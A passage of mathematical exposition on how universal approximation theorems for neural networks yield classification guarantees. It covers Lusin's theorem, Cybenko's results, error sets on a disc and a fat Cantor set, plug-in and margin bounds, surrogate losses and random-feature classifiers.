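The theorem implies that $f$ is continuous when restricted to $F$, but $f$ may still be discontinuous on its full domain at points of $F$. For example, the rule on $[0,1]$ that labels rational numbers 1 and irrational numbers 0 is discontinuous at every point. We can list the rational numbers and cover the $n$-th one with an open interval of length $\varepsilon/2^n$. These intervals have total length at most $\varepsilon$, and the rule equals 0 outside them, so $h=0$ satisfies the theorem.

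### From Lusin's theorem to networks

> **Theorem 3** (Cybenko). Let $\sigma$ be continuous and sigmoidal, and let $f$ be a measurable decision rule on the unit cube. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a one-hidden-layer network $G$ and a set $D$ of volume at least $1-\varepsilon$ such that $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $D$.

The proof has three steps:

1. By Lusin's theorem, with volume as the measure, there is a continuous $h$ that equals $f$ on a set $D$ of volume at least $1-\varepsilon$.
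2. By Theorem 2, there is a network $G$ with $|G(x)-h(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point of the cube.
3. If $x$ is in $D$, then $h(x)=f(x)$, so $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$.

We turn $G$ into a classifier by predicting 1 where $G(x)\ge 1/2$ and 0 elsewhere. If $\varepsilon\le 1/2$, then on $D$ the value of $G$ is above $1/2$ where $f=1$ and below $1/2$ where $f=0$. The classifier therefore agrees with $f$ on $D$, so the region where it errs has volume at most $\varepsilon$.

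Theorem 3 uses the same $\varepsilon$ to bound both the gap between $G$ and $f$ and the volume of the exceptional set. For labels, only the volume has to be small, and $G$ only has to stay within $1/2$ of $h$. But $h$ has to climb from 0 to 1 in the space between $K_0$ and $K_1$, which usually narrows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. So a smaller error set requires a steeper target more than a closer approximation.

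Cybenko presented Theorem 3 as answering the long-standing question of which decision regions a single hidden layer can produce. Nilsson had already shown that such a network can split any finite set of points into any two groups, and others had studied regions of particular shapes. The proof uses the sigmoid only in step 2, so any continuous nonpolynomial activation, including the ReLU, can replace it. Cybenko's Theorem 5 also allows sigmoids with jumps. Its proof approximates $f$ directly in average gap and doesn't need Lusin's theorem.

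Cybenko also comments that, because of continuity, some points must always receive incorrect decisions, which is true of the network's values but not of its labels. The logistic unit $\sigma(x-1/2)$ equals $1/2$ at $x=1/2$, so its labels match the threshold rule everywhere, although its values on $[0,1]$ stay between 0.37 and 0.63. More generally, for any closed region $A$, the continuous function $1/2-d(x,A)$ is at least $1/2$ exactly on $A$. A network may still fail to match $A$ perfectly because it has finitely many units.

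### Three claims about "almost everywhere"

A property holds almost everywhere if the points where it fails form a set of measure zero. For example, two rules that differ only at rational numbers agree almost everywhere. A set of measure 0.001 is small, but it does not have measure zero, so Theorem 3 does not give a network that equals the rule almost everywhere. It is easy to confuse the following claims:

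- For every $\varepsilon>0$, some network errs on a set of measure at most $\varepsilon$.
- There is a sequence of networks such that, at almost every input, all the networks from some position onwards are right.
- A single network is right at almost every input.

Theorem 3 proves the claim about a small error set. The claim about a sequence then follows. For each $k$, choose a network $G_k$ whose error set $E_k$ has measure at most $2^{-k}$. If infinitely many of the networks err at $x$, then for every $K$ the point $x$ lies in at least one of $E_K, E_{K+1},\dots$ The union of these sets has measure at most

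$$\sum_{k\ge K}2^{-k}=2^{1-K},$$

which is as small as we like, so the set of such points has measure zero. This is the Borel–Cantelli lemma. The position in the sequence after which all the networks are right depends on $x$, and there may be no single position that works for every input.

The lemma requires the errors to have a finite sum. Suppose the correct label is 0 everywhere on $[0,1]$, and the $k$-th network wrongly labels an interval of length $1/k$. Lay the intervals end to end, starting again at 0 whenever they pass 1. The error tends to zero, but $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$ is infinite, so the intervals cover $[0,1]$ infinitely many times and infinitely many networks err at every point. *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (Telgarsky, 2012) applies the lemma to random samples instead of inputs. The $i$-th sample fails to meet its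 error bound with probability at most $1/i^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many samples fail.

The claim that one network suffices is false in general. A counterexample is a disc in the unit square, with its points labelled 1 and all others 0. A ReLU network with $N$ units is linear on each of the pieces into which $N$ lines cut the square, so within each piece at most one more straight line separates its two labels. All the label changes therefore lie on finitely many lines. Each line meets the circle bounding the disc in at most two points, so some point on the circle is on none of the lines. The network's label is constant in a small neighbourhood of this point, but the neighbourhood contains some of the disc and some of its outside, both with positive area. The network therefore errs on a positive area, however many units it has.

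A different activation can match the disc exactly. The function $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)^2$ is continuous and not a polynomial, and it satisfies $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=t^2$. Four units therefore produce the squared distance from the centre, a fifth with $w=0$ supplies a constant, and thresholding the sum gives the disc. Whether one network can equal a rule almost everywhere depends on both the rule and the activation.

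It also depends on the input distribution. If only $n$ distinct inputs can occur, a theorem of Hornik and colleagues gives a network with $n$ hidden units that takes any prescribed values at all of them, provided the activation reaches 0 and 1. Digital data can take only finitely many values, so strictly speaking one network does get every possible input right. But there are about $10^{1888}$ possible 28-by-28 images with 256 grey levels, and the construction uses a hidden unit for each.

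Hornik and colleagues themselves misstate the quantifiers in their Corollary 2.1, which extends the approximation theorem to measurable functions. As printed, it asserts that there is a network $f$ and a set $K$ such that, for any $\varepsilon$, the network is within $\varepsilon$ of the target on $K$. That would make one network exact on $K$. The explanation below it makes clear that the network depends on the accuracy required. (The corollary also has an inequality the wrong way round: the measure of $K$ should be more than $1-\varepsilon$, not less.)

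### Where the errors lie: a disc

Cybenko points out that Theorem 3 limits the volume of the misclassified points but not their location. For a disc and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it allows the network to mislabel a patch of radius 0.056 at the disc's centre. For a closed region $A$, Cybenko gives a second construction that does control the location. Choose a width $w$ and let

$$h_w(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{d(x,A)}{w}\right).$$

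This ramp equals 1 on $A$, falls steadily with the distance from $A$, and reaches 0 at distance $w$. By Theorem 2, some network stays within $1/2$ of it everywhere. Predicting 1 where the network's output is at least $1/2$ is then correct on $A$ and at every point at distance $w$ or more, so errors can occur only in a strip of width $w$ just outside $A$. Since $A$ is closed, every point outside it is a positive distance away and leaves the strip once $w$ is small enough. The volume of the strip therefore tends to zero as $w$ shrinks, which gives another proof, for one closed region, that the error set can be as small as desired.

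For a disc of radius 0.4 in the unit square, the strip has area

$$\pi\big((0.4+w)^2-0.4^2\big)=\pi(0.8w+w^2).$$

With $w=0.01$ this is about 0.025, so at most 2.5% of the square is at risk. Reducing the area to 0.01 requires $w$ to be about 0.004, which gives the ramp a slope of about 250. Reducing it to 0.001 requires a ramp about ten times as steep.

A target with a smaller slope gives the same result if the network approximates it more closely. Let $h(x)=1/2+0.4-r$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre. This function has slope 1 and crosses $1/2$ on the circle, so a network within 0.002 of it misclassifies points only within 0.002 of the circle, again an area of about 0.01. In this example the ratio of slope to tolerance is about 500 with either target, so the difficulty remains.

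In high dimensions, a guarantee that the errors are close to the boundary is weak. Increasing the radius of a 100-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, so the added shell has about 1.7 times the volume of the original ball.

### Regions that are mixed everywhere: a fat Cantor set

A disc has a tidy boundary, but Lusin's theorem does not require one. Start with $[0,1]$ and remove the open middle quarter. From each of the two remaining intervals, remove a middle piece of length $1/16$; from each of the four that now remain, remove a middle piece of length $1/64$; and so on forever. The total length removed is

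$$\tfrac14+\tfrac{2}{16}+\tfrac{4}{64}+\cdots=\tfrac12 .$$

The remaining set $C$ is a fat Cantor set. It has length $1/2$ but contains no interval, because every interval overlaps one of the gaps.

Let the rule be 1 on $C$ and 0 on the gaps. Every point of $C$ has gaps arbitrarily close to it, so the rule jumps at every point of a set of length $1/2$. Theorem 3 still applies, as the following classifiers illustrate. After $n$ rounds of removal there are $2^n$ intervals left, with total length $1/2+2^{-(n+1)}$. A classifier that labels these intervals 1 and everything else 0 errs only on the gaps removed in later rounds, which have total length $2^{-(n+1)}$. Six rounds give 64 intervals and an error below 0.8%. That classifier changes its label 126 times, and a ReLU network with $N$ units has at most $N+1$ linear pieces on a line, so it needs at least 125 units. Each further round halves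 the error and doubles the number of intervals.

No network with ReLU or logistic units equals this rule almost everywhere. Such a network assigns label 1 to finitely many intervals. If any of them has positive length, it overlaps a gap in $C$, and the network errs there. Otherwise, the network errs on almost all of $C$.

The size of the error set still tends to zero as the ramp gets steeper, but much more slowly than for the disc. With $w=0.01$, the strip contains every gap of length up to 0.02, plus 0.01 at each end of the three longer gaps. Its total length is 0.185, compared with an area of 0.025 for the disc. For small $w$ the strip's length is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{w}$, so reducing it tenfold requires a ramp a hundred times as steep. The guarantee about where the errors lie is also nearly empty, since every point of $[0,1]$ is within $1/8$ of $C$.

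### Data on a curve

Theorem 3 measures errors by volume, but a classifier's error probability depends on $P_X$. If $P_X$ has a density that never exceeds $M$, a set of volume $\varepsilon$ has probability at most $M\varepsilon$, so the theorem also bounds the error probability. It gives no such bound if the inputs lie on a curve in the plane, such as a circle or a line segment, because the curve has area zero and the classifier could be wrong on all of it.

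In the disc example, the network with the ramp of width 0.004 may mislabel any point in the strip outside the disc. If every input lies on the circle of radius 0.402, which is inside the strip, the classifier can be wrong on every input even though its errors cover at most 1% of the square. High-dimensional data often lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, so this is a practical concern.

The remedy is to apply Lusin's theorem to $P_X$ itself, which works because the theorem holds for any finite measure. Telgarsky checks the conditions for an arbitrary probability distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and uses the result to show that weighted sums of decision trees can come as close as desired to the lowest possible loss. The argument for networks is similar:

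1. Choose a cube large enough that inputs fall outside it with probability less than $\varepsilon/2$.
2. Apply Lusin's theorem to $P_X$, which gives a continuous $h$ that differs from the rule with probability less than $\varepsilon/2$.
3. Choose a network within $1/2$ of $h$ on the cube, by Theorem 2 after rescaling the inputs.

The thresholded network disagrees with the rule with probability less than $\varepsilon$. On the circle of radius 0.402, the correct label is always 0, so the constant $h=0$ suffices.

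Hornik and colleagues had proved this version in 1989. They call two functions close if they are unlikely, under the input distribution, to differ by more than a small amount. In this sense, networks of S-shaped units can get arbitrarily close to any measurable function, whatever the input distribution. For bounded activations, Hornik's 1991 theorem about average gaps gives another proof. If the output differs from $f$ by $1/2$ or more with probability $p$, the average gap between them is at least $p/2$, so the thresholded network disagrees with $f$ with probability at most twice the average gap.

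If the rule is the Bayes classifier, some network disagrees with it on inputs of total probability less than $\varepsilon$. The weights in the excess-risk formula are at most 1, so the network's excess risk is also less than $\varepsilon$.

### Several classes

Cybenko states Theorem 3 for any finite number of classes, with $f(x)=j$ when $x$ belongs to class $j$. Rounding the output to the nearest whole number recovers the class wherever the network is within $1/2$ of $f$. If class 1 is cats, class 2 is lorries and class 3 is dogs, a continuous output has to pass through 2 between an image of a cat and an image of a dog, so rounding assigns some images in between to lorries. Theorem 3 permits this because those images can have a small total volume.

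Using one output per class avoids the problem. Output $j$ approximates the function that is 1 on class $j$ and 0 elsewhere, with error less than $1/2$ except on a set of measure less than $\varepsilon/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. The $k$ exceptional sets together have measure less than $\varepsilon$. Outside them, the correct output is above $1/2$ and all the others are below it, so the largest output gives the class. Hornik and colleagues extend their theorems to networks with several outputs in the same way.

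Kratsios and Bilokopytov (2020), in *Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation*, proved that universal approximation implies universal classification, with no reference to volume or probability. They start with any family of functions that is dense in the continuous functions, such as one-hidden-layer networks, deep networks or certain convolutional networks. A fixed final map, such as the logistic function, turns each output into a score between 0 and 1, and an input receives label $i$ if score $i$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. The classes must be open sets, but they may overlap, so an input can have several labels. (Their corollary for feed-forward networks requires only a non-constant activation, but it should require a nonpolynomial one.)

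For each class they construct a continuous target score that exceeds $\alpha$ exactly on the class, and they show that the scores of some sequence of networks converge to the target uniformly on every compact set. So for any compact subset $K$ of a class, every network from some index onwards assigns that class's label to every point of $K$. The same index works for all of $K$, which Borel–Cantelli does not provide.

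The guarantee, though, rules out missed labels inside a class but not false labels outside it. To make the ideal classifier continuous, Kratsios and Bilokopytov use the Sierpiński topology on the labels, in which $\{1\}$ is open and $\{0\}$ is not. Under this topology, even a classifier that gives every label to every input counts as converging to the ideal one. The network's scores don't exclude false labels either, because the target function in the proof equals $\alpha$ everywhere outside the class, and a score slightly above $\alpha$ produces a false label.

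A different target removes this weakness. Let the score equal $\alpha$ on the boundary of the class, and let it rise inside the class and fall outside it in proportion to the distance from the boundary, with cutoffs at 0 and 1. This function is continuous, so the same density theorem applies. The networks then also become correct on every compact set that touches neither the class nor its boundary.

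Kratsios and Bilokopytov also allow a fixed feature map before the network, provided it is continuous and maps different inputs to different features. A ReLU layer with as many units as inputs violates this condition, since it replaces every negative value with 0. They tested the effect on a regression problem, predicting Californian house prices. Adding ReLU layers of this kind at the input and output ends raised the mean absolute error on the test data from 0.320 to 0.876. When the added layers instead used an activation with a nonzero slope on both sides, the error was 0.318. The extra layers may also have affected training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loss of information.

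On the disc, the two-sided version controls where the errors occur, as Cybenko's ramp does. On the fat Cantor set, it guarantees much less than Theorem 3. The gaps form an open class, and the networks eventually label any given compact subset of them correctly. But every point of $C$ is on the boundary of that class, so the two-sided version guarantees nothing on $C$, which makes up half of the interval. Theorem 3 guarantees correct labels on all but a length $\varepsilon$ of the interval.

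## How approximation error turns into classification error

The argument through Lusin's theorem approximates the Bayes classifier, which usually jumps where $\eta$ crosses $1/2$. It also counts every disagreement with the Bayes classifier as a full error, even where the label is close to a coin flip. A second argument approximates $\eta$ and thresholds the approximation at $1/2$. In the running example, the target is the straight line $\eta(x)=x$ instead of a step. Both arguments show that some network has an error probability as close to $L^*$ as desired, but the second also bounds the excess risk in terms of the distance between the network and $\eta$.

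### The plug-in inequality

Let $f$ be any real-valued function and $g$ its plug-in classifier. Then

$$L(g)-L^*\le 2\,\mathbf{E}|f(X)-\eta(X)| .$$

Devroye and colleagues call this inequality well known and cite versions of it from 1966 onwards. It follows from the excess-risk formula. If $g$ and the Bayes classifier disagree at $x$, then $1/2$ lies between $f(x)$ and $\eta(x)$, so $|f(x)-\eta(x)|$ is at least $|\eta(x)-1/2|$. The disagreement raises the error probability at $x$ by $|2\eta(x)-1|$, which is therefore at most $2|f(x)-\eta(x)|$. Averaging over the inputs where they disagree gives the inequality, since including all the other inputs can only increase the right-hand side.

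The bound can be loose because it includes the gap at points where the classifiers agree. In the running example, $f(x)=x-0.1$ has an average gap of 0.1 from $\eta$, so the bound is 0.2. But the classifiers disagree only between 0.5 and 0.6, and the excess risk is 0.01. The factor 2 is still the best possible. If $f(x)=x$ below 0.9 and $f$ is slightly less than $1/2$ from there on, the average gap is just over 0.045, so the bound is just over 0.09, and the excess risk is exactly 0.09.

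A learner observes labels and not $\eta(x)$, so it cannot compute the gap directly. Squared error avoids this problem, because for every $f$ with finite squared error

$$\mathbf{E}(f(X)-Y)^2=\mathbf{E}(f(X)-\eta(X))^2+\mathbf{E}(\eta(X)-Y)^2 .$$

The last term does not depend on $f$ (in the running example it is $1/6$), so reducing the squared error on labels reduces the mean squared gap from $\eta$ by the same amount. Since the average gap is at most the square root of the mean squared gap, a function whose squared error is within 0.0001 of the minimum has an excess risk of at most 0.02.

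Many networks have one output per class, $f_1$ and $f_0$, which need not sum to 1, and predict the class with the larger output. Devroye and colleagues give a similar bound for these networks, in which the excess risk is at most the average gap between $f_1$ and $\eta$ plus the average gap between $f_0$ and $1-\eta$. At a point where the Bayes label is 1 but $f_1\le f_0$, the excess risk is $\eta-(1-\eta)$, which is at most $(\eta-f_1)+(f_0-(1-\eta))$.

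### The infimum over networks is the Bayes error

> **Theorem.** Let $\sigma$ be continuous and not a polynomial. For every distribution of inputs in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and labels in $\{0,1\}$, the infimum of $L(g)$ over the plug-in classifiers $g$ of one-hidden-layer networks of all sizes with activation $\sigma$ is $L^*$.

Devroye and colleagues prove this for sigmoidal activations. The proof combines five facts, for any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$:

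1. *The target.* The regression function $\eta$ is measurable and lies between 0 and 1. This is true of every distribution, and the proof assumes nothing else about $\eta$.
2. *A box.* As in the argument through Lusin's theorem, some box $B$ contains the input with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/3$.
3. *A continuous stand-in.* Continuous functions are dense in $L^1(P_X)$, so there is a continuous $h$ with $\mathbf{E}|h(X)-\eta(X)|\le\varepsilon/6$.
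4. *A network.* By the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, some network $f$ stays within $\varepsilon/6$ of $h$ everywhere on $B$.
5. *The cost of mistakes.* Inside $B$, a disagreement with the Bayes classifier costs at most $2|f-\eta|$. Outside $B$ it costs at most 1.

Adding the costs gives

$$L(g)-L^*\le \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{3}}_{\text{outside }B}+\;2\Big(\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{6}}_{f\text{ to }h}+\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{6}}_{h\text{ to }\eta}\Big)=\varepsilon .$$

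No classifier has an error probability below $L^*$, so the infimum is exactly $L^*$.

The box is necessary because step 4 does not constrain the network outside $B$, where a ReLU network can grow without limit. If the inputs are heavy-tailed, as with the Cauchy distribution, the average gap over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ can then be infinite, and the plug-in inequality gives no useful bound. After thresholding, an output of a million gives the same label as an output of 1, so the inputs outside $B$ add at most their probability to the classification error.

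(Lemma 30.2 of Devroye and colleagues, which contains this argument, has two slips. It asks for uniform approximation of every bounded function where it should say every continuous one. It also requires $h$ to be zero outside $B$, which may be impossible: if $\eta=1$ everywhere and the inputs fall outside $B$ with probability $\varepsilon/3$, any such $h$ has an average gap of at least $\varepsilon/3$. The proof works without this requirement.)

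The infimum in the theorem is not always attained. For the disc in the previous section, $L^*=0$ but every ReLU network has positive error. For a fixed number of units, the approximation error is positive for most distributions.

Devroye and colleagues note that the theorem still holds when the weights of a network with $N$ units are confined to an interval $[-\beta_N,\beta_N]$, provided $\beta_N$ tends to infinity. The network that achieves a given $\varepsilon$ has finite weights, so it satisfies the restriction once $N$ is large enough, with the output weights of any spare units set to zero. The bound $\beta_N$ can grow as slowly as we like, though slower growth may require many more units.

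Even the output weights can be fixed. In a committee machine, each hidden unit votes $-1$ or $1$ and the majority decides. Devroye and colleagues leave the corresponding theorem as an exercise. The idea is that repeating a unit $m$ times gives it a weight of $m$, and reversing the signs of its hidden weights and bias makes the weight negative. Whole-number weights are enough because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change the decision.

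### Where Lusin's theorem is needed

Step 3 follows from Lusin's theorem, which gives a continuous $h$ with values between 0 and 1 that equals $\eta$ except with probability less than $\varepsilon/6$, so the average gap is also less than $\varepsilon/6$. But step 3 requires only a small average gap, and one can prove directly that continuous functions are dense in $L^1(P_X)$ by approximating $\eta$ with a function that takes finitely many values, then interpolating between closed sets as in the proof for two labels.

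The other steps do not use Lusin's theorem. For a bounded, non-constant activation, Hornik's theorem on average gaps replaces steps 2 to 4, because it shows that networks themselves are dense in $L^1(P_X)$. We then choose a network with an average gap of at most $\varepsilon/2$ and apply the plug-in inequality once, without a box or a continuous stand-in.

Cybenko's Theorem 3 can also be proved without Lusin's theorem. If the average absolute difference between a network and a decision rule is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then by Markov's inequality the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more on a set of measure at most $\varepsilon$.

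### Uniform closeness and the margin condition

Suppose now that $|f(x)-\eta(x)|\le\varepsilon$ at every input. If $\eta(x)$ is more than $\varepsilon$ away from $1/2$, then $f(x)$ is on the same side, so mistakes relative to the Bayes classifier occur only where $|\eta(x)-1/2|\le\varepsilon$. Each costs at most $2\varepsilon$, and those at $\eta(x)=1/2$ cost nothing. Hence

$$L(g)-L^*\le 2\varepsilon\,P_X\big(0<|\eta(X)-1/2|\le\varepsilon\big).$$

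The plug-in inequality alone would give $2\varepsilon$. The extra factor is the probability of inputs whose label is nearly a coin flip. The margin condition with exponent $\alpha$ limits this probability:

$$P_X\big(0<|\eta(X)-1/2|\le t\big)\le C_0\,t^{\alpha}\quad\text{for all }t>0 .$$

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, combine the two inequalities to bound the excess risk by $2C_0\,\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$. They also show that the probability that $\eta\neq 1/2$ and the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier is at most $C_0\,\varepsilon^{\alpha}$.

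In the running example, $|x-1/2|\le t$ has probability $2t$ for $t$ up to $1/2$, so $C_0=2$ and $\alpha=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the plug-in inequality gives a bound of 0.2 and the margin bound is $2\cdot 2\cdot 0.1^2=0.04$. The worst case is 0.02, which occurs when $f$ is 0.1 too high just below the midpoint and 0.1 too low just above it, so every label between 0.4 and 0.6 is wrong. A continuous $f$ can do this by dropping steeply at the midpoint. The margin bound is twice the worst case because it applies the largest excess error in that region, 0.2, to every point, while the average is 0.1.

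The exponent is smaller if $\eta$ crosses $1/2$ more gradually. For $\eta(x)=1/2+4(x-1/2)^3$, with $x$ still uniform, the exponent is $1/3$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case excess error is 0.029, not much more than for the straight line. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, it is 0.000063, about thirty times the 0.000002 for the straight line.

Audibert and Tsybakov show that the exponent $\alpha$ is at most 1 for an ordinary decision boundary if $\eta$ has a bounded slope, so the margin bound is at best of order $\varepsilon^2$. They assume that the density of the inputs is bounded above and away from zero on a well-behaved region, and that $\eta$ takes values on both sides of $1/2$ arbitrarily close to some interior point. Larger exponents can occur when $\eta$ touches $1/2$ without crossing it. For inputs uniform on a ball, $\eta(x)=1/2-C\|x\|^2$ gives $\alpha=d/2$, but the Bayes classifier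 then predicts 0 almost everywhere, so there is no decision boundary to learn.

How much the margin condition helps depends on how we measure the gap between $f$ and $\eta$. The table gives the best guarantee, up to constants, when this gap is at most $\delta$. The middle row comes from a second lemma of Audibert and Tsybakov.

| Gap at most $\delta$ | No margin condition | Margin exponent $\alpha$ | $\alpha=1$ |
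|---|---|---|---|
| average | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| root mean square | $\delta$ | $\delta^{2(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ | $\delta^{4/3}$ |
| largest | $\delta$ | $\delta^{1+\alpha}$ | $\delta^2$ |

The bound based on the average gap does not improve, because $f$ may be accurate on nearly all inputs and badly wrong on a few that are far from the boundary. In the running example $\alpha=1$, but the function that falls below $1/2$ between 0.9 and 1 still has excess risk equal to the plug-in bound.

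### When the excess risk is exactly zero

If $\eta$ is always more than $\varepsilon$ away from $1/2$ and $f$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $\eta$, the plug-in classifier is the Bayes classifier, so a finite network can reach $L^*$ exactly. For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,0.4]$ and $[0.6,1]$, with $\eta=0.2$ on the left interval and $\eta=0.8$ on the right. The single logistic unit $\sigma(20(x-1/2))$ stays within 0.2 of $\eta$ on both intervals, and $\eta$ is 0.3 away from $1/2$, so the unit's plug-in classifier has error $L^*=0.2$.

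The empty space between the intervals matters because a continuous $\eta$ that takes values on both sides of $1/2$ must equal $1/2$ somewhere in between. Audibert and Tsybakov say that a "corridor" of probability zero between the two classes is sufficient for a smooth $\eta$ to stay away from $1/2$, and they believe it is close to necessary.

Now suppose there is no corridor, so that the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\eta$ jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the midpoint. Every continuous function then has a sup-norm error of at least 0.3. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the uniform bound is $2\cdot 0.3\cdot 1=0.6$, which is useless because every classifier satisfies it here. In general, continuous units can approximate $\eta$ arbitrarily well in the sup norm only if $\eta$ equals a continuous function on the inputs that occur, since a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.

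Yet the logistic unit crosses $1/2$ exactly at the midpoint, so it still has zero excess risk. A bound that allows large gaps on a few inputs comes much closer to this:

$$L(g)-L^*\le P_X\big(|f(X)-\eta(X)|>\varepsilon\big)+2\varepsilon\,P_X\big(0<|\eta(X)-1/2|\le\varepsilon\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the second term is zero. The gap exceeds 0.25 only between about 0.49 and 0.51, so the bound is about 0.02. The same inequality also applies to unbounded inputs, since the first term can include everything outside a box.

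### Good classification does not require a good estimate of η

All these bounds run in one direction: if $f$ is close to $\eta$, the excess risk is small. The converse is false. Let $\eta$ be 0.49 on the left half of the interval and 0.51 on the right half, with uniform inputs, so that $L^*=0.49$. Compare two functions:

| $f$ | Average gap from $\eta$ | Plug-in bound | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
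| 0 on the left, 1 on the right | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0 |
| $1/2$ everywhere | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first function is 49 times as far from $\eta$ as the constant function, but it is Bayes optimal. Its outputs are badly wrong as probabilities, since they are 0 or 1 where the true probabilities are close to 1/2. The constant function is close to $\eta$ everywhere but predicts 1 everywhere, which is the wrong choice on the left half. Devroye and colleagues remark that discrimination is generally much easier than estimation. An error probability close to $L^*$ is therefore no evidence that a network's outputs are accurate probabilities.

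### Logistic and hinge loss

Training usually minimises neither the number of errors nor the gap from $\eta$. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, notes that minimising the number of errors on the training data is typically NP-hard, so practical methods minimise a convex substitute, or surrogate loss. For this purpose we write the labels as $-1$ and $+1$, let $f(x)$ be a real-valued score, and predict the sign of the score. The surrogate risk is the average of $\phi(Yf(X))$, where $\phi$ is the loss. At an input $x$ it equals

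$$\eta(x)\,\phi(f(x))+(1-\eta(x))\,\phi(-f(x)).$$

Zhang calculates the score that minimises this expression for several losses. In each case the best score is positive where $\eta>1/2$ and negative where $\eta<1/2$, so its sign is the Bayes label. Let $\Delta$ be the excess surrogate risk, meaning the surrogate risk of $f$ minus the lowest possible. Zhang's Theorem 2.1 then gives the bounds in the last column:

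| Loss | $\phi(v)$ | Best score | Excess risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(1-v,0)$ | the Bayes label, $\pm1$ | $\Delta$ |
| Least squares | $(1-v)^2$ | $2\eta-1$ | $\sqrt{\Delta}$ |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-v})$ | $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ |

Minimising the hinge loss thus approximates the decision rule, and minimising the logistic loss approximates $\eta$, in the form of its log-odds.

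At an input where the score has the wrong sign, 0 lies between that score and the best one. Because the loss is convex, the surrogate risk there is at least as large as it would be with a score of 0. For the hinge loss, the risk is 1 at a score of 0 and $1-|2\eta-1|$ at the best score, so the excess is at least $|2\eta-1|$. A disagreement contributes the same amount to the excess-risk formula, so averaging over the inputs gives the bound. For the logistic loss, the excess is at least $(2\eta-1)^2/2$, and the square leads to the square root in the table.

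The last step is to show that networks can make $\Delta$ small. The hinge and logistic losses never change by more than the score does, so $\Delta$ is at most the average gap between the network and the best score. For the hinge loss, the best score is a bounded function, and by Hornik's theorem networks can make the average gap as small as desired. For the logistic loss, the best score is the log-odds, which are infinite where $\eta$ is 0 or 1, but restricting the target to values between $-10$ and $10$ raises the risk by at most $\ln(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.00005. Hornik's theorem requires a bounded activation, but pairs of ReLU units can form bounded sigmoids. The box from the earlier proof would not be enough here, because a wrong score of 1000 outside the box adds 1001 to the hinge loss but only 1 to the number of errors. So if the distribution is known exactly, minimising either loss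 over ever larger networks drives the error probability to $L^*$.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, identify the losses for which such a guarantee is possible. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever $\eta\neq1/2$, restricting the score to the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest achievable surrogate risk. For every such loss, they construct the largest function $\psi$ for which $\psi(L(g)-L^*)\le\Delta$ holds for all distributions. No useful bound exists for a loss that is not calibrated. The logistic loss is calibrated because it is convex and has a negative slope at 0 (*On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, 2023).

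Calibration for ordinary error does not always carry over to adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) gives a condition under which minimising a loss $\phi$ still leads to the lowest possible adversarial error. The average of $\phi(v)$ and $\phi(-v)$ must be below $\phi(0)$ for some $v$. Convex losses, such as the hinge and logistic losses, cannot satisfy this condition.

The square root makes the logistic bound loose when labels are fairly certain. Zhang points out that if $\eta$ stays at least a fixed distance from $1/2$, the bound becomes proportional to $\Delta$. If that distance is 0.4, an excess logistic risk of 0.01 limits the excess classification risk to 0.025, compared with 0.14 under the general bound.

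As with $\eta$, the converse fails, because a classifier can have low classification error and a large surrogate risk. Telgarsky constructs a problem with two staggered lines of points, one for each label, that a straight line separates perfectly. The line that best separates a finite sample still misclassifies a small region. Multiplying its weights by a large enough constant leaves its predicted labels unchanged but makes its surrogate risk as large as desired.

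The guarantee also depends on the family being dense, since $\Delta$ measures the distance from the best of all functions, not the best in the family. Suppose the labels are certain and a family contains only two scores. The first has size 1 everywhere and is wrong on 10% of inputs. The second is wrong on 1% of inputs, where it has size 1000, and has size 1 elsewhere. Their hinge risks are 0.2 and about 10, so minimising the hinge loss selects the first, which makes ten times as many errors.

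## Random-feature classifiers and their versions of the theorem

The previous section's proof that networks come arbitrarily close to the Bayes error relies on choosing hidden weights to suit the approximation. A random-feature classifier draws them at random instead. One design draws $N$ hidden units and fits an output weight to each. Researchers have arrived at this design several times, under the names random vector functional link, extreme learning machine and random kitchen sinks. The other design draws many complete classifiers and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Both reach the Bayes error in the limit, but the second usually takes far more draws.

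### Density for random units

Suppose we draw each unit's hidden weights and bias $(w,b)$ independently from a distribution on $\mathbb{R}^{d+1}$ with *full support*, meaning that it gives every nonempty open set positive probability, as a Gaussian does.

> **Theorem.** Let $\sigma$ be continuous and not a polynomial, and let the weight distribution have full support. With probability 1, the finite weighted sums of the drawn units are dense in $C(K)$ for every compact set $K$.

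The proof starts with the countably many balls in $\mathbb{R}^{d+1}$ that have rational radii and centres with rational coordinates. If a ball has probability $p>0$, the first $N$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, which tends to zero, so the probability that no draw ever lands in it is zero. A countable union of events of probability zero also has probability zero, so with probability 1 the draws land in every ball and are therefore dense among all possible weights.

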